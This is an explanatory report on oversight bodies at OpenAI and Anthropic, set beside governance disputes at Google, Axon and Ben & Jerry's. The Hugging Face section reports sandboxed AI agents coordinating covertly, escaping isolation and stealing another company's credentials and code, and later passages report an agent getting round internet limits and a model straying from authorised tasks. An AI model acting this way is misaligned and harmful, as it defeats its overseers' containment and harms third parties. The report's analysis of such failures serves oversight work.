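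Critics disagreed about how good the deal was. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so, though its failure tends to support his point. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) was more favourable, calling the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the nonprofit's mission.

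### How a release decision works

Before OpenAI launches a new model, its staff run the safety tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders then brief the Safety and Security Committee on the results. The committee also talks regularly with the safety and security teams and receives reports on models after their release.

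Almost all of this evidence comes from the company whose launch the committee is judging. Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom that Kolter testified in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Members can ask hard questions about a briefing, but they depend on the safety teams to tell them what it left out.

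Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, foresaw this weakness in November 2025, when he said he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Ten months later he signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no sign of any staff, though OpenAI would not necessarily have announced such hires. The California agreement obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If Kolter needs help and does not have it, he can therefore ask for it, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the company refuses.

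After the briefing, the committee can let the launch go ahead, ask for more evidence, require a safeguard or halt the release. OpenAI has not made public whether a launch needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it, which affects how hard a launch is to stop. The California memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions that relate to safety and security, but elsewhere it describes a power to halt releases. If the committee had four members and two opposed a launch, the launch would be blocked if it needed majority approval, but would go ahead if a majority had to vote to halt it.

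The answer should be in the contract between the nonprofit and the company, or in the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority. By September 2026, OpenAI had not published either document or explained which company actions count as relating to safety and security.

It is also unclear who can overrule the committee. The company's managers can't, if they keep to the agreements, but the nonprofit's full board might try. In early September 2026, if the committee still had the same four members, the other six of the board's ten directors were just enough to pass a motion without any votes from the committee. If those six took away the committee's power to halt releases, they would break the promise to California that the committee will keep that power. Reversing a single decision would be less clearly a breach, because the memorandum does not expressly forbid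 it. But the power to halt releases would have little effect if the directors who also run the company could cancel each halt the next day.

### Two formal requests for delay

In an interview with the Associated Press in November 2025, Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the power to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He said the committee's remit covered a wide range of risks, including cyberattacks, help with designing bioweapons, and chatbots' effects on mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

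Kolter did answer the question on 12 May 2026, under oath, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that the committee had many other times asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He testified that there had been no pushback. Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

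This is the best evidence so far that a safety researcher's seat has changed what an AI company does. It shows that in about its first twenty months under Kolter, the committee was willing to object and the company did not resist. The informal delays support the argument that capable directors get much of their influence by asking questions.

It is still hard to tell how much influence the committee had. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what had worried the committee. A two-day wait for a missing test report and a three-month wait over bioweapons would each count as one request. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has only asked for things they could easily grant. OpenAI also stood to gain from the testimony, since it was a defendant in the case. But Kolter was under oath, and he would probably have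 claimed more than two requests if he had wanted to exaggerate.

Kolter used the word "request" both times, although the agreements let the committee "require" changes. He may only have been polite, since someone with the power to order a delay may still choose to ask for it.

The committee has good reasons for working in private. It needs engineers to tell it about unsolved problems, and an engineer who expects her warning to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit will be tempted to soften it, or to say it aloud instead of writing it down. Some findings, such as a working way to bypass a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish. Executives may also agree to a delay more readily if investors and competitors never learn the reason for it.

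These reasons justify keeping the committee's discussions secret, but not the number of times it has delayed a release. Kolter gave that number in open court without identifying a model, which seems unlikely to make any engineer less candid with him. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long. These figures would fit in the annual public report on the company's mission that the California agreement requires. Not For Private Gain has asked for the first report to explain when and how the committee used its authority.

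### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from outside systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied some of its private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

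Staff had seen several warning signs, as Not For Private Gain set out from OpenAI's own reports and press coverage:

- In May, a team noticed that agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. Nobody understood at the time how serious this was.
- On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
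- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and started the cyber evaluations again three days later.
- OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations.

OpenAI's employees made the known decisions in this sequence. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation, which is the committee's only documented role in the affair. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called the intrusion a "foreseeable governance failure" and blamed choices that had "presumably landed on Altman's desk". He did not mention the committee.

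If the committee had heard about the message board by July and let the tests continue, it was partly responsible for the failure. It seems more likely that it had not heard, because the staff who saw the messages missed their significance, though no public evidence confirms this. In that case, the committee's right to information did not work when it was needed. In fairness to Kolter, a part-time committee cannot hear about every server crash, and models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. But a safety committee ought to hear quickly when agents get round their isolation in order to communicate.

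The intrusion also revealed a gap in how the committee works. Its best-known power applies when a model is about to be released, but some of the attackers were versions of an internal prototype that OpenAI was still testing. No launch was imminent, so nothing would have prompted a final review. The attorneys general gave the committee oversight of development as well as deployment, so it could probably have required monitors on every cyber evaluation. It is less clear whether it could have stopped a training run, because the strongest measure the agreements mention is halting a release.

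OpenAI also reorganised the staff on whom the committee relies. In May, Kolter had told the court which teams handled safety, including the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI then split up that team, and the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Other teams may do the same work equally well, but in the same month as the worst incident since it was formed, the committee lost people it had dealt with.

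### The pauses and the two Astra models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It said it would slow work on the model until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had told the White House about it. On 18 August the company said many training and testing jobs were still on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

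These announcements record decisions by management. The committee may have pushed for the slowdown privately, but if the framework already required it, managers who followed their own policy would have slowed down anyway. To have had influence, the committee would have had to make the slowdown longer or stricter than the policy required, and there is no public evidence that it did.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is a more direct test, because approving or stopping a major launch is the committee's central job. OpenAI designated the model critical for cyber capabilities on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in 2024, its leaders should have briefed the committee first, and they probably did. But *Not For Private Gain*, which collected what was public about the committee's work up to early September, reports no committee decision on Astra. The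 committee may have examined the model closely and cleared it, or it may only have listened to a presentation.

If the committee did review Astra, its standard was incomplete. OpenAI had promised in 2024 that the committee would approve a safety framework with clear criteria for launches. The Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, leaves the safeguards for critical models to a later update. OpenAI was meant to write that update before any model reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had designated Astra critical without making the update, and was improvising its precautions. The company had said in August that it would revise the framework. An expert chair is most useful when the written rules are incomplete, so Kolter's judgement may have mattered a good deal here. But the same gap leaves outsiders without a published test for checking the result.

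In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Near the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

In 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model shortly before its launch. The reports describe this as the company's decision after internal tests and do not credit the committee, although of all the decisions that year it looks most like something a strong safety committee would do. Managers had their own reasons to hold the model back, because another rogue agent would have been very damaging a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

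OpenAI continued to release related models. It published a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November. Both appear on its *Safety* page, in a list of nine posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. None of the titles mentions the committee or Kolter.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Bonta aimed these allegations at the company's culture rather than at Kolter. But a year earlier he had let the restructuring go ahead partly because the committee would oversee safety, and his decision to sue suggests he did not think that oversight had been enough.

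On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR's work includes the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access seemed much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The assessors could still reduce the committee's dependence on management for information, which is its most serious weakness, particularly if they can bring their findings to Kolter before a launch without going through the executives who want it.

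## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders a different kind of power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. The five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) own no shares in the company but elect a majority of its directors. They have no vote on launches and can affect them only by choosing directors.

The Trust started in 2023, but the directors it chose did not make up a majority of the board until 2026. Later that year, Anthropic's co-founders obtained a share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

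### How the trustees choose directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The Trust's designers thought this legal status was not enough, because the law lets directors consider the public but gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder".

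At the end of a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to add a new class of shares, Class T, all held by the Trust. The trustees can't sell these shares or earn anything from them, and the shares' main use is to elect and remove certain directors. The number of those directors would rise in stages, depending on the date and how much money Anthropic had raised, and would reach a majority of the board within four years. The Trust also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but this doesn't give it the power to block them.

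Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company, which has no vote. The short terms allow four trustees to drop a fifth who disagrees with them.

The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trust agreement allows enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company and its investors are therefore the most likely to sue a careless trustee, rather than the public that the Trust is supposed to protect.

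A safety researcher who becomes a trustee instead of a director may not learn of a launch before the public does, and she uses her expertise mainly to judge candidates for the board. But she has more leverage over the company as a whole. On a board of seven, a director needs three allies to pass a motion. If the trustees decide by simple majority, a trustee needs only two allies to determine who fills several of those board seats. She also spends less time with the executives, so it should be easier for her to make decisions they dislike.

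This arrangement suits a researcher who knows which directors would ask good questions. It works less well if no trustee knows this, because the trustees then have to rely on someone else's opinion of the candidates, and the obvious source is the company.

### The trustees and the directors they chose

Anthropic named the five founding trustees in its 2023 announcement. Later trustees include Ben Bernanke, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*. The table also lists four outside directors who joined the board after the Trust began.

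| Person | Position | Dates | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee, chair | From 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation |
| Kanika Bahl | Trustee | From 2023 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zach Robinson | Trustee | From 2023 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity |
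| Paul Christiano | Trustee | 2023 to 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | From 2025 | Head of a national security think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee | From 2026 | Former California Supreme Court judge |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | By November 2026 | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Jay Kreps | Director | 2024 to 2026 | Head of Confluent, a data software company |
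| Reed Hastings | Director | From 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director | From 2026 | Former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | From 2026 | Head of Novartis, a drug company |

Christiano is the only person in the table who clearly fits the term "safety researcher". A more generous count would include Matheny, who had founded CSET, Helen Toner's research centre. Both left early. Matheny stepped down in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at a US government institute. (In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.)

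The Trust appointed its first director, Kreps, in May 2024, the month after Christiano left. Searches for directors take months, so Christiano may have helped choose Kreps, but there is no public record of what Christiano argued for during his roughly seven months as a trustee.

The trustees were slow to use their power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the charter set the final stage of the Trust's growth for 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. One participant noted that Anthropic had raised more than that and guessed that the Trust already had three of the five board seats, but its appointees did not form a majority until Narasimhan joined in 2026.

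The trustees may simply have chosen each appointee carefully, since good candidates are busy and often have conflicts of interest. The charter also gave the board some control over the timing, because the eight months began only when the board made its determination. There is no evidence that the board delayed the determination, but it was an odd choice to let the directors influence when they would lose control.

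The majority did not last long either. When Narasimhan joined, the Trust had chosen three of the seven directors (Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan) and probably a fourth, Liddell. Kreps left on 22 May 2026, which reduced the Trust's choices to three, as many as the stockholders had elected: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president) and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The Trust kept its right to elect a majority, but for the time being its directors could not outvote the others.

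### The founders' share and the listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first of seven drafts gave the founders no special share and left control with the Trust. A later draft added a single Class F share, held by Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven Anthropic co-founders, including both Amodeis.

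Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of 26 October, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | General stockholder matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board |
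| F | Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, because each founder has one vote on how to use it. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. A tie could occur if, for example, one founder left and the other six divided evenly.

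Anthropic amended the filing in November and sold shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the final terms, the Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The trustees have a say in four of Anthropic's seven board seats but can fill only three by themselves. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the Trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director also requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company"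 and is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told DT Next that the changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company". He is right about the company's everyday business, in which the Trust was never supposed to take part. But in a serious dispute between the Trust and the founders, the seventh vote is likely to decide the outcome, and the trustees lost sole control of it.

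### Who can overrule the Trust

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, along with either the board or the other stockholders. But it called the Trust an experiment, and it added these "failsafe" provisions in case the experiment failed. The required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats.

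Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, criticised this arrangement in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published the details, and he argued that the company had never shown the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. If a few big investors could abolish the Trust, the trustees might never risk a confrontation with them. The obvious candidates were Amazon and Google, which had both put billions of dollars into the company.

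The filing confirms the main part of his objection, that the trustees do not always have the last word. It largely resolves his complaint about secrecy, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe who controls it. His worry about outside investors is out of date, because all the voting shares other than the founders' carry 49.9% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot outvote the founders. Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which have no general votes, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

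This also makes a description from June out of date. On the day Anthropic submitted its first draft, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged the company's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. After the listing, the founders and employees are the most important group to watch.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the filing and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the most generous or richest employees have the most say.

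The employees might act as a check on the founders. They can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and they can also refuse to help the founders overrule the trustees. Some have called for the company to slow the training of new models, and if the Trust acted over a clear danger, the founders would have to persuade these employees that the trustees were wrong. But the staff would probably side with executives they knew if the trustees could not explain their reasons for acting.

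The founders' power has no fixed end date. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it lapses only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, followed by a 450-day transition. At least five of the seven founders would have to leave, and the process would then take about a year and a half. Anthropic would cancel the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Mowshowitz expects the Trust would effectively run the company from then on.

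At that point, the directors would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, making it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the whole board at once. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. The planners seem to have worried more about outsiders seizing the company after the founders leave than about the founders themselves.

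### Removing a chief executive on a board of seven

The Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it has to work through the directors. In a hypothetical case, the trustees suspect that the chief executive is hiding failed safety tests from the board. Three directors hold seats that the Trust fills alone, three hold seats that the stockholders fill, and one holds the shared seat.

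1. The trustees have to find out about the tests. They do not sit on the board, and their right to notice covers major changes to the company, so a hidden test result would probably fall outside it. They depend on a director or an employee to tell them. A chief executive who deceives the directors is likely to deceive the trustees as well.

2. Three of the five trustees must agree to act, assuming that a simple majority is enough. They vote their share as a unit, so the other two cannot support the chief executive with a separate vote. But if three would rather wait for better evidence, nothing happens.

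3. The trustees ask the directors they elected to dismiss him. These directors owe their duties to the company and may refuse. With all seven present, the motion needs four votes, so even if all three of the Trust's own directors agree, they need one more.

4. If one of those three directors refuses, the trustees can replace her. They cannot replace the seventh director unless the nominating committee consents, and they have no say over the other three seats, because the founders' 50.1% decides those elections.

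5. The board votes again. If the seventh director joins the Trust's three, the chief executive loses his job by four votes to three. If the seventh director supports him, the motion fails by the same margin. If the seventh seat is empty, a three-three tie also leaves him in place. Under Delaware's usual rule, a board of seven needs four directors for a quorum, so the Trust's three cannot simply meet without the others.

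6. The decision has to survive. The former chief executive could remain a director if the founders kept him on the board. They could ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust, and the staff could threaten to resign.

Since neither the Trust nor the founders can fill the seventh seat alone, the natural choice is someone both sides trust. That director might judge a dispute more fairly than a supporter of either side. But disagreement about whom to appoint favours the founders, because if the committee turns down every candidate, the seat stays empty and the chief executive is safe as long as the other three directors support him. The trustees therefore have a strong reason to settle on a seventh director before any crisis, when the founders have less reason to object.

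The trustees could still have influence without completing these steps. A chief executive who knows that several directors answer to the Trust may run an extra safety test if a trustee asks for one. How much he does for the trustees depends on whether he thinks they could win a dispute. Since the listing, winning would be harder without the seventh director.

### The case for a slow, indirect power

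Anthropic's argument for the Trust starts from the premise that AI might harm people who never do business with an AI company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate over the risks they take on, but the general public can't, and the law has not kept up with the technology. Directors ordinarily answer to stockholders, so the Trust's designers wanted most of the board to answer to someone else as well.

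They expected the trustees to influence rare, extreme decisions and not to interfere in daily business, where they thought safety and profit mostly went together. The Trust could make sure the company's leaders had good reasons to check new models for catastrophic risks, or protect them from theft by foreign governments, instead of caring only about reaching the market first.

For that purpose, a slow process has some advantages. Trustees who have to persuade each other and then the directors are less likely to act on a rumour. They also have time to prepare an explanation for the staff, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. Gradual growth gave the company time to correct mistakes in the design, and the designers had lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in it beforehand. A slow process is much less useful against a dangerous launch planned for next week, because the trustees would need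 a director who was already willing to object.

The structure could also help the company resist a buyer. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had distrusted him. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. Directors whose seats depend on the Trust would also have less reason to fear angry investors if they turned down an offer.

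The trustees' lack of a financial stake is the best part of the design. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million Class A shares for each co-founder, including some options and other rights. At the listing price, each holding is worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but each could keep around $4 billion. Even if they are completely sincere about safety, each would lose a fortune if a delay halved the share price, while the trustees would lose nothing.

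Someone who is financially independent may still be unwilling to object, or unable to tell when an objection is necessary. Mowshowitz argues that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He means that its members are better suited to keeping a company honest and well run than to judging whether a new model could cause a catastrophe.

The filing supports him. Anthropic says it intends the Trust to consist of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees who joined after Christiano left include a central banker, a judge and a national security specialist, all from outside AI safety research. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not AI safety researchers either.

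Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company has to test products that could kill people, report the side effects to regulators and sometimes abandon a drug after spending a fortune on it. He probably knows how staff behave when a launch depends on a test result, but he is less likely to notice that an AI evaluation measured the wrong thing. The committee has only two members, so both must agree before it can act by majority. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it has no agreement with an attorney general to protect its powers.

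A good reply to Mowshowitz is that, two years before the Trust reached a majority, OpenAI's directors understood the safety issues well and still lost, partly because they handled the dismissal of their chief executive badly. Trustees who have run large institutions might handle such a dismissal better, and they can ask safety researchers for advice. But advice helps only if the trustees know when to ask for it, and a Trust without a safety researcher is more likely to miss early signs of trouble. Including one or two researchers among the five trustees would fix most of this while keeping the others' experience.

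### What the Trust has changed

The Trust's only documented effect on Anthropic is its board appointments. Of its appointees, Hastings became the lead independent director, and Narasimhan sits on the safety and risk committee. It is unclear whether the board would look very different without the trustees, since a company preparing to list would probably have recruited well-known executives anyway.

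The Trust is not known to have delayed a model, removed a director or made Anthropic change a safety decision. The best place to look for such a case would be the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for how much testing and protection its models need as they become more capable. The board is supposed to consult the Trust before changing this policy, but the board makes the final decision. It has approved several revisions since 2023, and the public record does not show that the trustees strengthened, weakened or blocked any of them.

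This record is weak evidence against the Trust, because the Trust had chosen only a minority of the directors for most of its existence. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing when it consulted the Trust about the policy and whether the final text differed from the draft the trustees saw.

Investors do not seem to have expected much trouble from the Trust. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that investment managers had called him repeatedly before the listing but asked little about how the company was governed. He thought Anthropic would choose safety over money, and that this might put some investors off. Anthropic warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. Investors may have disbelieved the warning or decided that the likely profits justified the risk.

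The changes before the listing tested the trustees more directly than any product launch, since their own authority was at stake. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic could reduce the Trust's powers only with the agreement of the trustees or of a large supermajority of stockholders. If the trustees agreed, they gave up sole control of the deciding seat just before Anthropic became far more exposed to investors. They may have had a good reason, such as believing that the founders would protect the mission better than public stockholders would. If stockholders overruled them, Stein-Perlman's warning came true before the listing.

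## Google, Axon and Ben and Jerry's: what happened when outside overseers objected

OpenAI's safety committee has not explained its two requests for delay, and nobody outside Anthropic knows of a decision that its trustees opposed. Google, the police supplier Axon, and Ben & Jerry's have all had public disputes with their outside overseers. The overseers at Google and Axon could only advise, but those at Ben & Jerry's held most of the seats on a board whose powers the company's owner had accepted by contract.

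### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on difficult uses of AI such as face recognition. Google had published AI principles nine months earlier, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The council was due to meet four times that year and had no power over any product.

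Five of the eight members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the computer scientists Joanna Bryson and De Kai, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The other three were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

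Employees objected mainly to James, who had publicly opposed a bill to ban discrimination against gay and transgender people. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her. They argued that AI systems already tended to fail minorities, and that someone who opposed legal protection for them should not help Google decide what was ethical. Some critics also objected to Gibbens, a drone executive, because her work reminded them of Project Maven. In Google's defence, a council that advises on public questions probably should include people with different politics.

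The members disagreed about what to do. Acquisti withdrew within days, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Bryson stayed and defended her decision. Floridi publicly criticised James's appointment but kept his own seat, hoping to be useful from inside. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

Google never received any advice from the council, so we can't tell whether it would have listened. The pressure that ended the council came mostly from employees, whom Google needed far more than any adviser. Acquisti's withdrawal added to the embarrassment, but Google could have replaced him. The members who stayed gained nothing by it, because Google could end the council whenever it wanted.

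### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of academics, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, was a member, and the Policing Project, a centre he runs there, supported the board's work. The board had no veto, but it published its reports, so outsiders could compare its advice with what Axon did.

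In June 2019 Axon's ethics board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras. It found the technology too unreliable, particularly because it was less accurate for women and some races. An officer who receives a false match may stop or even shoot an innocent person. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

This is good evidence of influence, since both the advice and Axon's answer were public and the company gave up a product that police forces might have bought. But Axon lost little, because it had no such product on sale and face recognition was already becoming controversial. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it the month before.

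The second dispute was over drones armed with Tasers. Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use the drones only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. The majority knew that Axon might go ahead regardless, so the board also worked on the safeguards a trial would need.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to surveillance cameras. The board had rejected a much narrower proposal and had not reviewed this one. Its members objected publicly. On 5 June Smith said Axon was pausing the project, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They published their reasons the next day.

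Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it. That member presumably objected to the new plan, or to Smith's decision to announce it without consulting the board.

The vote in May did not restrain Smith, but three days of public criticism and the loss of most of the board were enough to make him pause. The resignations probably contributed, because Smith expressed regret over them when he announced the pause. But civil liberties groups and much of the press had also condemned the idea of flying weapons into schools.

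Circumstances also helped the members. Axon had used the board to show that it took ethics seriously, so losing it was embarrassing. The nine left together and explained why, which made it hard for Axon to treat the matter as one person's grievance. The drone was still only a plan, so Smith could stop without giving up any sales.

The objections have had a more lasting effect on drones than on face recognition. By late 2025 Axon had not put an armed drone on the market. But in December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early research rather than a product launch. The company could fairly say that the technology had improved since 2019 and that it had never promised to avoid face recognition permanently.

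Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or independent testing. In 2019 he and his colleagues had been able to review the idea before Axon sold anything, but by 2025 he was criticising a trial that had already begun. Although the resignations had helped to stop one project, the people most likely to object to the next one had lost their access to the company.

### The independent board of Ben & Jerry's

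Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the business to promote social causes. When the consumer goods multinational Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed to divide control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the original contracts to describe the arrangement.

Unilever appointed the chief executive, who managed the money, the operations and all the staff. An independent board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. The board also distributed the company's charitable donations. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only a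 majority of them could have one of the nine removed.

These directors therefore had much more formal power than Axon's advisers, and the right to enforce it in court. But they depended on Unilever's staff to carry out their decisions, and could not even control what appeared on the company's website.

For about twenty years, Ben and Jerry's directors settled their disagreements with Unilever in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that this would betray the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. If so, they influenced the decision without anyone outside the company seeing it at the time. However, this account comes from the directors' 2022 lawsuit, and they had an interest in presenting events this way.

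Relations broke down in July 2021. The directors had decided that selling ice cream in the occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand. Israeli law did not let the company's licensee, Avi Zinger, sell in Israel while refusing customers in the settlements, so Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not agreed to this, and they said so to NBC News.

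At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the Israeli business to him, including permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to use their power over licensing to end the sales, but as the owner Zinger no longer needed a licence.

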